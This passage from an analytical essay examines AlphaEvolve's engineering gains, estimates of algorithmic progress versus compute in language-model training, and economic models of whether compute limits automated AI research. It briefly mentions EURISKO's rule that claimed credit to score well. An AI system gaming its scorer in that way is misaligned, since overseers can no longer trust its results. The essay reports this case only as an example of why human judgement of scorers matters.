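Google's scheduler assigns each computing job to a machine. A machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the available machines. The formula outperformed the existing one in a simulator and on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google then deployed the new formula everywhere, and according to Novikov and colleagues, it continuously recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

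AlphaEvolve also improved the kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. A kernel is a small program that a chip runs over and over. This one splits large multiplications into tiles that suit the chip's memory, and engineers had written rules for choosing the tile sizes. AlphaEvolve's rules made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The work took days instead of the months engineers would have needed. AlphaEvolve separately sped up the kernel for attention, a central operation in Transformers, by 32% in one configuration used to run a finished model.

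The evidence on chip design is weaker. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip, and the designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that other design software caught the same inefficiency later in the process. The finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) makes larger claims, describing the system as a regular tool in the design of the next TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says one proposed circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon, though he gives no figure for the saving and may be referring to the 2025 rewrite. Google also reports that AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing a cache, a small fast memory, in two days instead of months. Klarna, a payments company,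 used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is much more than the 1% gain for Gemini, but Gemini's code had probably already had far more expert attention. Google chose these examples, and it sells access to AlphaEvolve.

Work elsewhere suggests that the method does not depend on Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) applied a similar search to chip placement, which means arranging a chip's components to keep the wires short. The system trained its language model on the scores, much as Zoph and Le had trained their controller. Taking the best of 16 attempts, its wiring was 0.7% to 4.2% shorter than that of DREAMPlace, an established placement program, on seven test chips, though it had trained on four of them. A general coding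 agent built on the much larger GPT-5.5 did worse than DREAMPlace on four of the seven, with wiring 90% longer on one. At least on this task, the search procedure around the model mattered more than the model's size.

### What a 1% cut in training time is worth

Making the Gemini kernel 23% faster cuts its running time by about 19%. If that reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5% of training time.

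The 1% also looks small beside the field's usual pace. The 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues report for 2019 to 2026 comes to about 2.55 times a year at a steady rate. A 1% cut in training time multiplies efficiency by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Such gains multiply, so one should compare their logarithms:

ln(1/0.99) / ln(2.55) ≈ 0.011

This is 1.1% of a year's progress, or about four days. It would take more than 90 such cuts to equal a year's progress, and a system that found one every month would raise efficiency by only about 13% a year. This measure tracks the time needed to match GPT-2. Progress on the largest models may be slower, but it would have to be far slower to change the conclusion. On the same scale, Primer's factor of 4.2 is worth about a year and a half. This estimate is generous because Primer was compared with an older model, not with the best human designs of 2021.

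A 1% saving is worthwhile for Google, since it would come to $1 million on a $100 million training run. AlphaEvolve also freed engineers for other work. But the gain was far too small to set off self-sustaining acceleration, in which each gain helps to produce the next, because making Gemini slightly cheaper to train does not make AlphaEvolve noticeably better at finding the next improvement.

### What people supplied, and what machines have taken over

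| Search | Limits of the search | Starting point | Scorer | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | People chose the layer types and filter sizes | No finished design | Accuracy on 5,000 photographs | People enlarged the network and tuned its training |
| So and colleagues | People chose the basic operations | Copies of the Transformer | Perplexity after a fixed training budget | People kept two changes and dropped the others |
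| Novikov and colleagues | People marked the code that could change | A simple program or the one in use | A function written by the user | People checked important code and deployed it |

Machines have taken over much of the work in the first two columns. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines in any programming language, so nobody has to list the permitted parts. Its starting program can be very crude, and the 48-multiplication method came from a simple one. For certain matrix sizes, though, the team got better results by putting its own ideas into the starting program.

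In the 2025 cases, humans still decided whether to deploy the results. The engineers also limited the harm that mistakes could do. The scheduling formula only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found suitable, and the tiling rules affect the kernel's speed but not its results. Automatic tests of the new attention code had covered only random inputs, so human experts confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs.

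People have automated the evaluator, which scores candidate designs, less than any other part of the search. In a diagram by Novikov and colleagues, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?" Later accounts divide the work the same way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as "typically provided by the user". In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a project on computing with encrypted data, a programmer supplied the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator. In its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, Google Cloud also asks customers for working code and their own measures of success.

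Writing a scorer can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They often realized what they should have asked for only after seeing its output. A language model could write the scoring code, and AlphaEvolve can already use one to grade qualities such as simplicity. But someone still has to notice when a high-scoring program is not what anyone wanted, as Lenat did with EURISKO's credit-claiming rule.

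With a good automatic scorer, no person has to judge each attempt, so AlphaEvolve can work through thousands of programs without anything like Lenat's twelve-hourly reviews. Its developers also call the need for such a scorer a limitation, since it excludes problems that need experiments by hand. Much of AI research falls between these cases. A computer can score a faster kernel in seconds, but to score a new way of training a language model it has to train one. Training a small model takes less compute, but Primer's layer proportions show that a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Deciding which small-model results to trust is a large part of research taste. An automatic scorer that could do this reliably would need to train large models, which takes a great deal of compute.

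## Language-model training: gains from ideas and gains from computing power

Primer's factor of 4.2 is small compared with the overall improvement in language models. Since the early 2010s, researchers have replaced almost every part of the training method, and companies have increased the compute in their largest training runs by a factor of many thousands. Both changes made the models better. Progress has depended heavily on the people who thought of the new methods if those methods produced most of the improvement, but if most of it came from more compute, a laboratory with mediocre ideas and a huge budget might have got nearly as far.

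In his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers should stop building their own knowledge into their systems and work on search and learning, which keep improving as computation gets cheaper. He saw the same pattern repeatedly in seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their knowledge of a problem into a program, which was satisfying and worked for a while, until a general method using much more computation overtook it. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs that tried to reason like a strong player. In Go, the programs that won combined search with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition and computer vision, methods that learned from data displaced the rules and features that experts had designed.

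Sutton chose these cases himself, and he did not try to measure how much of each success was due to computation. Several groups have tried to measure this for language models.

### How to measure better methods

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. For each one they had the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the publication date, and a score for predicting text from Wikipedia or Penn Treebank. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as the model and its training text grow, and added the date:

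loss = P / (N × e^(at))^α + Q / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, t is the time in years, and P, Q, α and β are constants. Better methods let a model reach the same loss with fewer parameters and less text, and a and b are the yearly rates of these two gains. If a recent model with one billion parameters predicts as well as an older one with three billion, its effective parameter count in the formula is three billion. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year.

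In Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which other authors usually round to 3. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to gains of about 6.3 to 1.8 times a year.

This method measures algorithmic progress indirectly, as the improvement left over once the formula has accounted for model size and the amount of training data. Anything else that improved results over time is therefore counted as algorithmic progress too. For example, Ho and colleagues cannot separate better algorithms from better training text, and they acknowledge that researchers may have adopted more favourable ways of testing their models. The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this is false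 and could badly distort the result, because the laboratories with the most compute may also have the best methods.

### Estimates from two to ten times a year

Anson Ho, the study's lead author, has since given a higher figure. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), written for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, he guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year. His 80% interval runs from 2 to 50. He says this personal guess might change from day to day, and Epoch AI doesn't present it as its own. The new figure also includes the later stages of training, while the 2024 study measured only pretraining, the first stage.

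Several of the estimates Ho compares come from a simpler method, picking a level of capability and measuring how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Because there are few models to compare at any one level, this method can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

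Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained models with old and new methods instead of relying only on published results. They estimate algorithmic gains in pretraining of about 2.1 times a year at the scale of leading models. For small models, they think the gain may have been only 20-fold in a decade, or about 1.35 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same research with higher rates, 2.5 times a year for leading models and 1.5 times for small ones.

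Training compute has grown faster than most of these rates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 5-fold for the models trained with the most compute. To compare the two, researchers multiply algorithmic efficiency by training compute and call the product effective compute. The last column of this table shows the share of growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, that comes from better methods if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

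| Estimate | Stage of training | Gain in efficiency per year | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | Pretraining | 2.1 times | 33% |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | About 3 times | 42% |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training | About 10 times | 60% |

Computing power contributed more than better methods according to the two pretraining estimates, but less according to Ho's recent guess. Ho and colleagues estimated that from 2014 to 2023, algorithms gave a gain of about 22,000 times, while compute grew about a million times. They extrapolated the algorithmic figure from the yearly rate and never saw a gain close to that size in their data.

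Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, find a larger role for compute, at least for the best models. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Over that period, the compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while progress shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

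Ideas mattered much more for cheaper models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues also found that two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, even after adjusting for release date. Some of that difference probably reflects specialisation for particular tasks, but the same spending can still produce different results.

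### Two innovations that gain value with scale

Gundlach and colleagues first looked for the individual ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most of the newer versions contributed little to the gain. A newer way of encoding each word's position made training 44% more efficient, a newer activation function 17%, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate less than 5%.

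The gains from four of the improvements did not multiply when combined. Their separate measurements implied that together they should have made training about 3.5 times more efficient, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33 times. They compare reversing an improvement to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts need a modern engine, so the test would exaggerate how much the new engine had contributed.

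All the innovations the researchers tested, plus those they could not test but took estimates for from other papers, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the remaining gain appeared only when the researchers trained models of different sizes and compared how quickly each design improved with more compute.

The older design was the LSTM, which reads text in order and carries a running summary from one word to the next. The Transformer, Google's design of 2017, lets each position in the text draw directly on all the earlier ones, and during training it can process every position at once. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to both:

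loss above the minimum = k × C^(−s)

C is training compute, k is a constant, and the minimum is the loss that remains because text can't be predicted perfectly. The exponent s was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Ten times more compute therefore reduces the loss above the minimum by 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the Transformer. An LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times more compute to keep up with a Transformer that gets ten times more. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute thus multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

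The other large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that a laboratory with ten times more compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times more text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that this rule gave large models too little text. Under their rule, the same laboratory should make its model about 2.8 times larger and train it on 3.5 times more text. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model that DeepMind built to test it. The two rules recommend very different models at large scale, so using the better one helps more there.

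Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer improved training efficiency by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. These estimates are for about 10²² operations, the amount of compute they take as typical of leading models in 2023. Multiplied together, the factors give a total gain of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of that gain, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88%.

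These numbers are uncertain. The experiments ran for three days on eight graphics processors, and none of the LSTMs used more than about 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by a factor of about 100,000. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two innovations accounted for most of the gain in every case.

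The 2024 study had estimated that using a Transformer was worth only 7.2 times as much compute. Its formula assumes that a Transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, so the advantage barely grows with compute. The two papers' estimates therefore differ by a factor of almost 50, mainly because of their different assumptions about scale. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on this point because they measured how the advantage changes with compute. But neither paper tested LSTMs at the scale of modern models, and nobody is likely to pay for such a test.

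A laboratory could record rapid yearly algorithmic progress just by using more compute, without any new research, if its models are compared with an older design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a laboratory trained the same modern design every year with more compute, the design's efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but would not grow relative to an ordinary Transformer.

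### Dividing the credit

Suppose an idea makes training 2 times more efficient on a small computer and 20 times more efficient on one that is 1,000 times larger. The table shows the effective compute in each case, which is the compute the old method would need for the same result.

| | Small computer | Large computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 1,000 |
| New method | 2 | 20,000 |

A laboratory that moves from the old method on the small computer to the new method on the large one gains a factor of 20,000 and ends up with the same model whichever change it makes first. If it adopts the idea first, the idea brings a factor of 2 and the larger computer then brings 10,000. If it buys the computer first, the computer brings 1,000 and the idea then brings 20. On a logarithmic scale, the idea accounts for 7% of the gain in the first case and 30% in the second.

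Asking what would have happened without the idea or without the large computer doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. The result would have been 20 times smaller without the idea and 10,000 times smaller without the computer. These losses multiply to 200,000, ten times the actual gain of 20,000, because both include the same factor of 10. That factor exists only when the laboratory has both the idea and the computer, so there is no fact about which of them produced it.

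Economists often divide such a gain with a standard method called the Shapley value, which averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could have arrived. Here it gives the idea a factor of about 6.3, or 19% of the credit, and the computer the other 81%. Ho and colleagues used this method to attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement since 2014 to larger models and datasets. The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but the shares it produces don't exist independently of the rule.

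The 80% to 90% that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute needs similar care in interpretation. The leading models in their data were Transformers, and LSTMs would have improved less with the same extra compute. Some of the gains they credit to compute therefore depended on the Transformer, which was invented in 2017 and standard by 2022.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this dependence in an appendix. In their model, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising only A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising only T to 1,000 gives 10,000, and raising both gives a million. In this model, researchers with a fixed amount of compute can increase capability only until A reaches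 T.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less discouraging explanation. Researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because their employers kept buying larger computers, which made those ideas the ones worth finding. Had compute stopped growing in 2015, they might have looked for methods that suited small models. The history of the past decade cannot show how well that search would have gone, but the answer matters for forecasts of whether better research could make up for a slowdown in compute.

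### The human work behind the computation

The usual reply to Sutton is that people had to find the general methods that made use of the computation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this point in *A Better Lesson*, published within days of Sutton's essay. Sutton had counted image recognition as a success for computation. Brooks observed that although the networks learned automatically, people had built human knowledge into them by designing them to recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture.

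The Transformer supports both sides of this argument. It has less built-in structure than an LSTM, since it does not have to read text in order, and its great strength is that it can use many chips at once. This makes it an excellent example of what Sutton means by a general method that uses computation well. But people had to invent it, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a laboratory that had only bought more chips for its LSTMs would have needed several hundred times more compute by 2023. The Chinchilla rule is a smaller example of the same thing. It contains no knowledge of language, only a way to allocate compute, and people needed hundreds of training runs to find it.

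People also had to supply the computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the growth in compute to better hardware, which has increased computation per dollar by a factor of about 1.5 each year, and to investment, which has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year over the last decade. On a logarithmic scale, over two-thirds of the growth came from higher spending. The rest came from the people who design and manufacture chips, whose work these studies count only as computing power.

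Measures of efficiency that count arithmetic operations also leave out much of the software engineering. Before a company can train a large model on thousands of chips, engineers have to work out how to split it among them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measures omit this work because it does not reduce the number of operations. The measures also omit FlashAttention, a widely used method that makes training faster by handling memory better, so the statistics count the gains from such work as increases in compute.

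Some of the gain attributed to algorithms in these estimates came from better training data. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If training efficiency had improved tenfold each year, it would have risen about a millionfold over that period, but the two designs are too similar to make that believable. He thinks better data explains a good part of the difference, though he is not sure the numbers add up. Laboratories used to train models on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and spend billions of dollars on data, including practice problems for reinforcement learning.

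A model that learns from the output of a larger model, called its teacher, can take little compute to train. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. An estimate that includes such models therefore counts the benefit of the teacher's compute as an improvement in method.

The evidence supports most of what Sutton claimed about computation, and it suggests that engineers contributed fewer ideas than one might expect, though two of them mattered enormously. It does little to show whether the next such idea has to come from a person. An architecture is human knowledge built into a program, and if Sutton is right, researchers should expect search and learning to take over its design too. The search that produced Primer is an early attempt, but it started from copies of the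 Transformer and tested its changes on small models, where an idea like the Transformer yields little of its benefit. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some ideas might look worse than existing methods until someone tries them at scale. Human researchers also face the opposite problem. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

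## Staff and computing power at four AI laboratories

Testing an idea at the scale where it matters takes a lot of compute, so an AI laboratory has to pay for chips as well as researchers. Extra researchers might make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments and abandoning bad ones sooner. If they can't, a laboratory that already has enough staff would gain little from hiring more people or from adding a large number of AI systems that do research.

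Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied the question using data on staff, wages and compute at four companies. The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

### What a company does when chips get cheaper

Whitfill and Wu assume that labour and compute combine into research effort through a formula that economists use for many industries:

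F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r)

K is the compute available for research, L is research labour, γ is the weight on compute, and r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). Because σ is the same however much of each input a company has, they call the formula a production function with constant elasticity of substitution.

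The elasticity, σ, describes how a cost-conscious company responds to prices. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the company raises its compute per worker by σ%. If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 1, compute per worker also doubles and the budget split stays the same. If σ is above 1, compute per worker more than doubles and a larger share of the budget goes to compute; economists call such inputs substitutes. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. At zero, the company keeps the same compute per worker whatever the prices, as a haulage firm keeps one driver per lorry.

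This gives Whitfill and Wu a way to measure σ, because the price of a calculation fell steeply over the decade while wages did not. They fit

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Each company gets its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the result. They find that σ is 2.58. If that is right, a doubling of wages relative to compute leads a laboratory to use six times as much compute per worker, and chips and researchers are easy to exchange.

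### Opposite answers from the same data

Improving a very large model may require fairly large experiments. The biggest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so experiments close to the size of the leading models became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which K is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. They calculate K by dividing research compute by training compute.

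| What the laboratory buys | Price relative to wages | σ | Standard error | Standard error allowing for poor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of compute | Fell | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Near-frontier experiments | Rose | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more experiments.

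In both versions, wages became a smaller part of these companies' research spending. If chips were getting cheaper, the companies were replacing staff with chips, but if experiments were getting more expensive, they were paying more for something that staff could not replace. Better financial records alone would not show which version is right, because the two differ on what the companies were buying.

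The data are also poor, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They concede that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation fits 98% of the variation.

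The second estimate stays close to zero or below it in all of Whitfill and Wu's checks. The first is less stable, falling to 1.49 when they use only the years from 2020 and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. An estimate of 0.89 would make chips and researchers mild complements. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar throughout, which seems to overstate the similarity.

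The two calculations do give one reason to doubt the first version. If it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the estimate unchanged, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. This supports the view that researchers need large experiments, but the evidence is weak because both calculations use the same assumed ratio.

### How much unlimited researchers could do

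When σ is below 1, extra labour runs into a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, works through a case in which labour and compute have equal weight:

Y = (0.5K^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r)

Y is the speed of research. K and L are 1 at their present amounts, which makes Y 1 as well. If r is −0.2 and K stays at 1, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the part in brackets falls towards 0.5. Since 0.5^(−5) is 32, an unlimited number of researchers would make research at most 32 times faster.

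The next table gives the speed of research for other values of r, with compute unchanged.

| r | σ | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 31.6 | No limit |

The ceiling is the same for AI researchers as for people, because L counts research labour of any kind. Without adding chips, a company would get no further with a million excellent AI agents than with a million excellent people.

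With r below zero, AI labour alone can't speed up research without limit, but this gives little support to the claim that progress depends on human engineers. Research stops in the formula if L is zero, but the labour doesn't have to be human. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and agents that can do the work of 99,000 more, and the agents can do every part of the job. If all the people left, L would fall by 1%. With r at −0.2, and the present 1,000 people as the starting point, research would slow by about 0.3%.

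Human researchers matter more if agents can do only part of the job. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into many tasks and assumes an elasticity of 0.61 between them. (Unlike the elasticity Whitfill and Wu estimated, this one describes how far a surplus of finished code, say, makes up for a shortage of good ideas.) If agents can do half the tasks and the laboratory can run unlimited agents, his formula limits research to about 5.9 times what the same people would achieve alone. If agents can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. With an elasticity of zero, the limits would be 2 and 10, as in Amdahl's law. People remain necessary in all these cases, but how much they limit progress depends heavily on how well a laboratory can work around the tasks that only they can do.

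### The argument over the formula

Before Davidson wrote, researchers at Epoch AI had suggested that compute would soon hold back automated research. They cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That makes r about −0.4, which in Davidson's version of the formula limits research to less than six times today's speed.

Davidson thinks the comparison with factories is a poor guide. Economists usually estimate these elasticities from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold. In the table, doubling the researchers gives almost the same result in every row below the first, so it is hard to distinguish a ceiling of 6 from one of 1,000 using such data. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give higher elasticities, perhaps because companies reorganise their work to suit whatever they have most of,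 and fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days.

The factory studies also measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI systems doing research might be cleverer or faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the question is a good one, and the formula has no term for researchers' ability.

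Davidson also argues that laboratories need compute only as a means of running experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that these experiments grow as the models do. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

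That reply is logical, but it relies on the usual measures of algorithmic progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, extra compute alone can raise those measures, so steady measured progress is weak evidence that researchers kept finding ideas at a steady rate while large experiments got scarcer.

Davidson bases his own estimate of r, between −0.2 and 0, mostly on where he thinks the ceiling lies. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could tune every part of the software, stop failing experiments early and learn more from small ones. They might also find a way to improve AI that needs few large experiments, and one such way would be enough. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can instead accept a low ceiling.

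He adds that the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little in the early stages. A tenfold increase in labour speeds up research 2.8 times at −0.2 and 3.2 times at 0, but at a thousandfold increase the two speed-ups differ by a factor of three.

A more basic objection is that compute has grown far more than staff. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, and no laboratory's staff grew by anything close to that. Suppose research compute grew 1,000 times more than staff, starting from equal weights and with r at −0.4. By the end, another 1% of compute would speed up research by only 0.06%, while another 1% of staff would speed it up by 0.94%. Companies would then have little reason to buy more chips and would spend most of their money on staff. In fact, they have kept spending enormous sums on chips.

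The formula still works if it counts near-frontier experiments instead of compute. The number of these experiments has changed much less than the number of calculations, and companies have to buy more chips every year just to run as many as before. So this is a good objection to strong complementarity between staff and raw compute, but it doesn't refute the second of Whitfill and Wu's versions.

### Experiments inside a laboratory

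Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. This would avoid a weakness of the historical data, in which wages, chips and models all changed together, but it would be expensive. The trial would be cheaper with AI labour in place of people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

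The managers' answers might show which input is scarcer today, but they could not settle the argument about ceilings, because a manager would have to distinguish a speed-up of 1.38 from one of 1.41. The trial needs much larger differences, and AI labour makes them practical, since a company can run a hundred times as many agents for a week without hiring anyone. A hundredfold increase in labour would make research 2.0 times faster if r is −1, 6.0 times faster if r is −0.2 and 10 times faster if r is 0.

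Even this trial would measure only current agents. If a hundred times as many agents added little, the cause might be a shortage of chips for experiments, or the agents might all have had the same mediocre ideas. To find out which, the company would also need to vary the agents' compute. A trial on small models would also provide little evidence about near-frontier experiments, and few companies will give several teams near-frontier budgets for an economics study.

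### What the budgets show

Until someone runs such a trial, spending gives a rough measure of what each input contributes. Suppose a laboratory spends $30 million on researchers and $70 million on compute, and the last dollar spent on each buys the same progress. If the last dollar of compute bought more, the laboratory would gain by moving money from wages to compute. With equal returns, 1% more staff costs $300,000 and 1% more compute costs $700,000, so the extra compute adds 7/3 as much progress as the extra staff. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, the two elasticities add up to 1, so they are 0.3 for staff and 0.7 for compute, the same as their shares of the budget.

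Real companies make mistakes and cannot hire or build instantly, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that the shares still show what a company believes about its inputs. However, the shares reflect only the last unit of each input, so an input with a small share can still be necessary.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If the same share holds for research as a whole, 10% more researchers would add about 3% to research effort.

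The shares also affect the ceiling. Davidson gave labour and compute equal weight, in effect assuming that each takes half the budget. If compute takes two-thirds, the ceiling with r at −0.2 falls from 32 to 1.5^5, or about 7.6. Much of the argument about r is therefore also about the weights, which get far less attention.

The companies' hiring suggests that they valued additional staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that total staff at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025, or four to nine over the two years. The stock of AI chips, at a growth rate of about 3.3 times a year, would have grown 11 times in the same period. Staff grew almost as fast as the stock of chips, but the staff figures include sales and support workers, and the companies had many more customers by the end of the period.

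### Nine dollars in ten on something other than the final run

Laboratories use most of their research compute to find out what works. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI used its compute in 2024, starting from figures that the company had shown to investors. The figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research, though the accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI guessed that research cost $2 billion in 2024, which brings research and training together to $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs behind OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million, or 10% of that total.

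The other 90% is experimental compute in a broad sense, which includes trial runs, models that OpenAI never released, and generating training text with other models. The estimate is also rough. For GPT-4.5, the largest model of that period, Epoch AI used a range of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the lowest figures gives $130 million for that run, and multiplying the highest gives $1.2 billion.

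Two Chinese companies later provided a check on this result when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 22.6% of research and training compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They had expected companies behind the leaders to devote a larger share to final runs than OpenAI, since such companies can copy what works and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

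These figures cast more doubt on the study of the four laboratories. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute, which they estimated from published models. If OpenAI spent nine times as much on everything else as on its final runs, their figure for its research compute in 2024 is too low by a factor of about 27. An error by the same factor every year would not affect the result, because the calculation depends on changes within each company. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the error was the same every year.

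The division of compute also shows why research taste is worth money. In 2024, the usefulness of about $4.5 billion of OpenAI's compute depended on what people chose to run. A researcher who could have cut that spending by a tenth without losing any results would have saved about $450 million, nearly the cost of all the final training runs.

### The bidding of 2025 and hiring in 2026

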